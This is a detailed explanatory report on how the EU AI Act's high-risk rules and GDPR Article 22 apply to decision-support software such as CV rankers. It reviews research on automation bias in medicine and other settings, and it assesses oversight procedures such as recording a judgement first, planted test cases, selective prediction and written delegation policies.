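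The exclusion can also apply to a tool that monitors the decision-makers. The Commission describes a program that checks whether recruiters have departed from their company's earlier hiring patterns. The program could meet condition (c), but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

The exemption does not cover products that are high-risk because they need an outside safety assessment. A company whose stroke detection software needs such an assessment could not avoid the high-risk duties by calling the software preparatory.

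### The Commission's draft of May 2026

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The consultation was to run until 23 June, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that it closed in July. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The final version will not bind the courts, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

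The Commission reads the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A preparatory tool may supply general information, but a tool that evaluates a specific case plays a "decisive role" and cannot qualify for the exemption. By this standard, most of the scores and recommendations that courts, lenders and hotline workers use are more than preparatory.

A provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and software meant to rank applicants still has that purpose when a recruiter reviews the ranking. Human involvement matters only if it helps to show that the software's own task is minor. One of the Commission's examples is a program that searches an applicant's records and rates the applicant as low, medium or high risk. Employers may move applicants labelled high risk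 down the list or exclude them before anyone opens their file. The Commission treats the program itself as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances, even though the official process includes human review.

The draft takes a similar approach to software for managing workers. It counts software as making decisions even when a manager formally decides, if the manager "significantly relies" on the output. This is close to the CJEU's test for credit scores and has the same weakness, that the Commission does not explain how to measure reliance.

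Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. Suppose one program extracts job titles from CVs, another estimates how relevant each title is, and a third adds up the points. The first might be exempt if a company sold it separately for filing documents. In this chain, however, it helps to rank people, so the Commission would judge all three programs as one high-risk system. The draft applies the same principle to agents that work together through linked actions.

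A product's advertising can matter as much as its design. The Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid a high-risk classification if the provider's examples or sales materials promote those uses. A general-purpose product can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

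The examples make it hard to separate exempt recruitment programs from high-risk ones. A program that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but one that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist from CV databases and social media is high-risk. With either program, the recruiter may type in "five years of experience" and receive a list of names. The draft describes the exempt program's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, so the Commission seems unsure which condition the program meets.

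The exempt program can also affect hiring more than the draft suggests. If it misreads the dates in 3% of 1,000 CVs, up to 30 qualified people may be missing from the recruiter's search results, even though the program has not ranked anyone.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. Before selling a system, they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that classified it wrongly to avoid the rules. The database gives authorities a list of systems to check, but a provider saves money if it claims the exemption and nobody investigates.

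### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that deployers must assign this oversight to competent people and tell those affected about the use of AI.

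For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it does not specify how many reviewers there should be, how long they should spend or how often they should disagree with the software. An employer could train a recruiter and provide a button for rejecting the ranking, but allow only four hours for 1,000 CVs. Even with well-designed software, the recruiter would then have about 14 seconds for each CV.

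Technical standards could make the duty more precise, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

This delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Legal 500 points out that these dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

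A high-risk system already in use before the rules start to apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep using an older scoring program for many years without meeting Article 14.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules protect anyone. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require, such as judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong.

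Green argues that an ineffective oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because it legitimises the system. An agency can answer doubts about a flawed algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had neither the time nor the information to notice the error. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using the algorithm.

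The AI Act's defenders can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements. Providers also have to manage risks, document the system and confirm that it meets the Act's standards before they sell it. The Commission's draft supports this reply, because under it, having a human reviewer does not exempt a ranking tool from any of these duties. Human reviewers can also be useful, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County sometimes were.

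This reply rebuts the claim that the Act relies on a reviewer alone, but it does not show that reviewers will catch the errors that the other checks miss. Article 14 also does not require a company to test its reviewers, for instance by inserting wrong scores and counting how many they reject.

The Act does include a step at which regulators could ask for such evidence. Public bodies and some private companies must assess an Annex III system's effects on fundamental rights, and describe how people will oversee it, before they use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. If the final template required test results as well as a description, it would meet part of Green's demand.

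### One CV-ranking tool under both laws

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. A program compares each CV with the job description and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring CVs, spends three minutes on each and finishes in two and a half hours. Reading all 1,000 would have taken 50 hours.

The program is high-risk under the AI Act. The draft guidelines describe a nearly identical tool that produces lists such as "top 5 candidates" and lets recruiters override them. The Commission considers that tool high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The program also profiles people, since it evaluates their suitability from personal data, so none of the four conditions could exempt it.

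According to Data Protection Report, an employer that builds the program itself, for example by instructing a general chatbot to sift CVs, may have to meet the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

Under the GDPR, the outcome depends more on what the recruiter does.

| How the employer uses the program | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| It only organises CVs in a database, and a recruiter reads them all | Probably does not apply | Exempt under the draft |
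| It scores the CVs, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 | Applies to the other 950 | High-risk |
| It scores the CVs, and a recruiter reads them all but rejects nearly everyone with a low score | May apply, as with credit scores | High-risk |
| It scores the CVs, and a recruiter reads them all and often departs from the ranking | Probably does not apply | High-risk |

In the second row, the program has in effect rejected 950 people. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the employer would need one of the three exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants who want the job would find it hard to refuse. The employer could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but one objection is that a recruiter could have read the CVs in 50 hours. The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would remove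 that objection.

Even if an exception for contracts or consent applied, the 950 applicants would have the right to give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Few are likely to use these rights if they don't know that a program rejected them.

In the third row, it may matter who runs the program. If an outside company controls the scoring and sends the results to the employer, its position resembles SCHUFA's, and the score may itself be a decision. If the company only follows the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible under the GDPR, and the question is whether the recruiter's reading is more than a token gesture.

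An applicant covered by Article 22 can also ask for an explanation. A rank is harder to explain than a loan refusal because it depends on the other applicants. Telling an applicant that they came 61st would help little, but the employer could say that they scored 72, the 50th person scored 75, and they would have scored 78 if the program had counted two years of freelance work. The applicant could then point out that this work was on their CV.

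The GDPR already applies to this program. If a private employer starts using it before 2 December 2027 and its design never changes significantly, the AI Act's oversight duty may never apply.

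## Working procedures meant to keep human judgement independent

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should remain aware of automation bias, but the Act does not specify working procedures for this. Researchers have tried several that might help, mostly in short experiments on written cases or old images. Some work only for certain people, and most take extra time.

### Wrong suggestions

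Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers supplied a wrong category for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

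| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not learn which radiologists could catch a mistake. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images.

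*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong so often. The direction of the effect is unclear, since frequent errors may make radiologists suspicious, but radiologists who see only one a month may stop checking for them. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how the same people would have read the images unaided.

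A smaller experiment includes that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience helps, but the mammography results suggest that a hospital can't rely on it.

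### Doctors who had grown used to AI

Getting advice can also affect what people do without it. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Each examination was then randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the software. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

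*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less thoroughly. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance over the video when detection software was running.

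The study was observational, and the patients changed between the two periods. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, but this cannot explain the drop, because adenomas were more common in men and the change should have raised the detection rate. However, the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect detection, and it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

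If the effect is real, trials may also have overstated the software's benefit. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap arose because doctors who had used the software had become worse at finding them without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial was run.

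Another tool seems to have had the opposite effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software that checks a clinician's work during a visit and shows a red warning when it finds a likely mistake. Over time, fewer visits began with a red warning, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. However, those who most often left warnings unresolved got worse again toward the end, and may have stopped paying attention. A tool that comments on work already done may teach people more than one that gives its findings first, but the two settings are too different to establish this.

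### When a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

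The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. Where people outperformed AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but where AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks with the same design, from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, illustrate the pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
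| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the software. This is a problem for organisations that want a person to check very accurate software, because that is where a check is most likely to make the result worse.

The experiments' results varied greatly, and none is more recent than June 2023. Most also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that the typical participant handled 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

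When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate could be due to chance (interval −0.18 to 0.48). No experiment directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The result is still a concern for offices that never learn which of their refusals were mistaken.

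Newer trials also find that some people trust the machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in one randomised trial, even though the model did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A procedure that makes people more sceptical could therefore cause mistakes in some hospitals even if it prevents them in others.

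### Recording a judgement first

Writing down an answer before seeing the machine's prevents anchoring, the mistake of starting from the machine's answer and adjusting too little. It also lets an organisation calculate the switch rate, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the machine's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures in an experiment with 199 people. People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. On average, they followed wrong advice less often under these procedures than when they saw a recommendation and its explanation straight away.

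A medical trial was less favourable. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the group that answered before seeing it scored 82%. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored close to 90%.

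The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions exactly. Its main drawback is that people may stick with their own answer when the AI's is better.

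The doctors' answers also anchored the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it could see the doctor's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a similar influence toward both good and bad recommendations. A second opinion from an AI that has seen the first may only repeat it, so the software should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

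### Pauses and advice on request

A compulsory pause gives people time to think before they accept a system's suggestion. If they have to request the suggestion, they may work on the case themselves first. Designers can also require people to give a reason why the suggestion might be wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues found that participants liked the most effective of these designs least, and that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three such procedures failed to reduce the bias in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and that those who dislike mental effort benefited least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

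Requiring staff to wait before deciding may not be enough. If Cigna had made its doctors wait 30 seconds before each denial, a doctor who still had not opened the patient's file would have learned nothing from the wait. Showing the software's advice only on request has a different drawback, because staff who already undervalue the software may never ask for it.

### Evidence without a recommendation

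Software can flag a blocked artery, or a contradiction between two records, and leave the conclusion to a person. That person then has no recommendation to follow and no need to justify departing from one. Albright's study of Kentucky supports this approach indirectly, since recommendations there changed bail decisions even though judges already had the risk information.

Direct evidence is scarce because most experiments add an explanation to a recommendation instead of replacing the recommendation. Explanations alone are a weak safeguard. In an earlier study cited in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased predictions and found that a visual explanation did not remove the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

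*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* suggests that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. A radiologist can check a marked artery in seconds, but a caseworker who receives 40 pages supporting a fraud score may need as much time to check them as to investigate the case from the beginning.

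Showing people only part of a system's reasoning is a compromise between giving no explanation and giving a full one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. People relied less on the system's wrong answers with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations reduced that reliance further.

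If software shows evidence without a recommendation, people have to combine the evidence themselves, which takes longer and produces less consistent decisions. Whoever chooses the evidence can also steer the decision. For example, a program that shows a judge only a defendant's missed court dates still influences the judge's view, even though it makes no recommendation.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

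In selective prediction, the software answers the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a person. Designers usually assume that people decide these remaining cases as they would without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, based on written descriptions. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have more than one. The clinicians had no AI help with the first three patients. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers only the decisions where the researchers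 had marked the AI's prediction for withholding.

| | Correct decisions | Treated when unnecessary | Untreated when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented unnecessary treatments but not missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The 78 clinicians who had used decision support before showed little of this effect, so training might help, but they also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

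The researchers knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong prediction along with a few correct ones. Real software has to estimate when it is wrong, and some of its confident answers will be mistaken. Those mistakes would matter more under a proposal that the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar made at the transplant symposium. AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, using AI help only when unsure. This would save a great deal of work, but no clinician would see the confident mistakes, such as the cancers that scored low in the MASAI trial.

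### Planted test cases

Software regularly inserts artificial images of weapons into airport X-rays of ordinary bags so that the screeners' employer can count how many they catch. An office can similarly test its reviewers by planting wrong outputs among the real ones. Dratsch and colleagues did something similar with their 12 wrong suggestions, as did Anthropic when it inserted a dangerous command into each tester's session.

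A manager can test whether a reviewer catches 90% of errors or only 70% by planting errors in the reviewer's cases and setting a passing score. Even if the planted errors are equally difficult and catching one does not change the chance of catching the next, the result can still be wrong by chance.

| Planted cases | Needed to pass | Chance that a 90% reviewer fails | Chance that a 70% reviewer passes |
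|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |

Keeping both risks below 5% takes 41 planted cases. Comparing two reviewers takes more, because luck affects both scores. The manager would need about 62 cases per reviewer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case handles 48 in an eight-hour day. If one case a day is planted, the test takes 41 working days, about two months, and uses nearly seven hours of the reviewer's time. Planting more would shorten the test, but it would also make errors more common than in normal work, which may make the reviewer more alert than usual.

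Somebody has to remove planted cases before they lead to a real refusal or operation. The manager must also count how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. The score covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. None of these experiments tested whether planted cases make reviewers more careful, but telling reviewers what they missed would give them the feedback that Berger and colleagues found that most studies lacked.

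### Withholding outputs at random

An organisation that hides outputs at random, as researchers did in Dane County, needs more cases to detect a smaller effect on staff decisions. If staff act on 70% of flagged cases when they see the flag and 40% when they don't, about 42 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 75% and 70%, the same chance requires about 1,250 cases in each group.

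The colonoscopy study shows a problem with this method. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. If they found adenomas in 30% of patients with AI, the benefit would appear to be 7.6 percentage points against the later figure but only 1.6 against the earlier one. An organisation should therefore measure its staff's performance before introducing the software, because it cannot recover that baseline later.

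Jabbour and colleagues' result suggests that staff may draw conclusions from a notice that the software has withheld its answer. The organisation could avoid this by switching the software off for whole days, as the Polish centres did.

To measure the switch rate, staff could record a first judgement in every test case, then see the output in a random half of the cases and look again without it in the other half. If they change 30 of 100 answers after seeing a contrary output, but 5 of 100 comparable answers after only a second look, the output accounts for about 25 of the 30 changes.

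An organisation can judge whether such changes are good by counting corrected mistakes separately from cases in which the AI misled someone who had been right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) does this for doctors.

Withholding the system's output for one group of cases takes no extra reviewer time, but the people in that group may lose a benefit. This risk is easier to justify for a new fraud score than for a stroke alert that hospitals already know saves time.

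### Written delegation policies

An organisation can also decide in advance which steps the software may take alone. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose two documents for doing so. In the first, a team must justify using an agent instead of simpler software and name a measurable benefit beforehand, such as a 20% reduction in discharge delays over 90 patients. In one example, a proposed code-review agent fails this test because an ordinary language model with a fixed set of steps would be enough.

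The second document sorts actions into three tiers. Here is how it would apply to an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital:

| Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| Advisory | Flag discrepancies and draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders |

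The policy also requires the agent to stop in certain cases, such as when a gap in the chart data is still unresolved after two hours. If two parts of the system disagree about a patient, a clinician must settle it. Any change of model requires retesting the limits as well as accuracy.

Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not tested the documents in a working organisation. The prohibited tier is the most convincing part, because engineers can enforce it by withholding the necessary permissions. The advisory tier depends on whoever approves the drafts, and a clinician who approved 97% of them unread would still count as human oversight unless the policy also set a review time or required planted test cases. Writing and updating the policy takes staff time, and the rules will go out of date if nobody revises them when the work changes.

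### Short deadlines and large volumes

Procedures that rely on extra thought work least well when people are in a hurry. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure strengthened their anchoring on the AI's output. Experienced pathologists relied on the output less. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to outputs that are harder to check, and this is likely to get worse when they have less time.

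| Procedure | When time is short | When volume is high |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | Fails if there is no time for a full judgement | Fails unless staff do it only for a sample |
| Pauses or advice on request | Pauses fail because they use up the available time | Pauses create a backlog, and requests can become routine |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Works if people can check the evidence at a glance | Fails if each case requires a long file |
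| Passing doubtful cases to a person | Works if somebody is available at once | Saves work, but leaves the other cases to the software |
| Planted test cases | Reveal missed errors but give no extra time | Work well, because a few among many cost little |
| Withholding outputs at random | Measures influence, but may delay urgent help | Works well, because a small share is enough |
| Written delegation policy | Bans hold if the software enforces them, but approvals may become a formality | The same |

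Sampling can make some of the slower procedures practical. In the screening example with 585 flagged cases, recording a ten-minute judgement before seeing the score would take 97.5 hours for all of them but less than ten hours for one in ten. The sample would show the manager how strongly the score influences the staff. It would protect the people in the other 526 or so cases only if the manager responded to a bad result by raising the threshold, hiring more reviewers or giving the existing ones more time.
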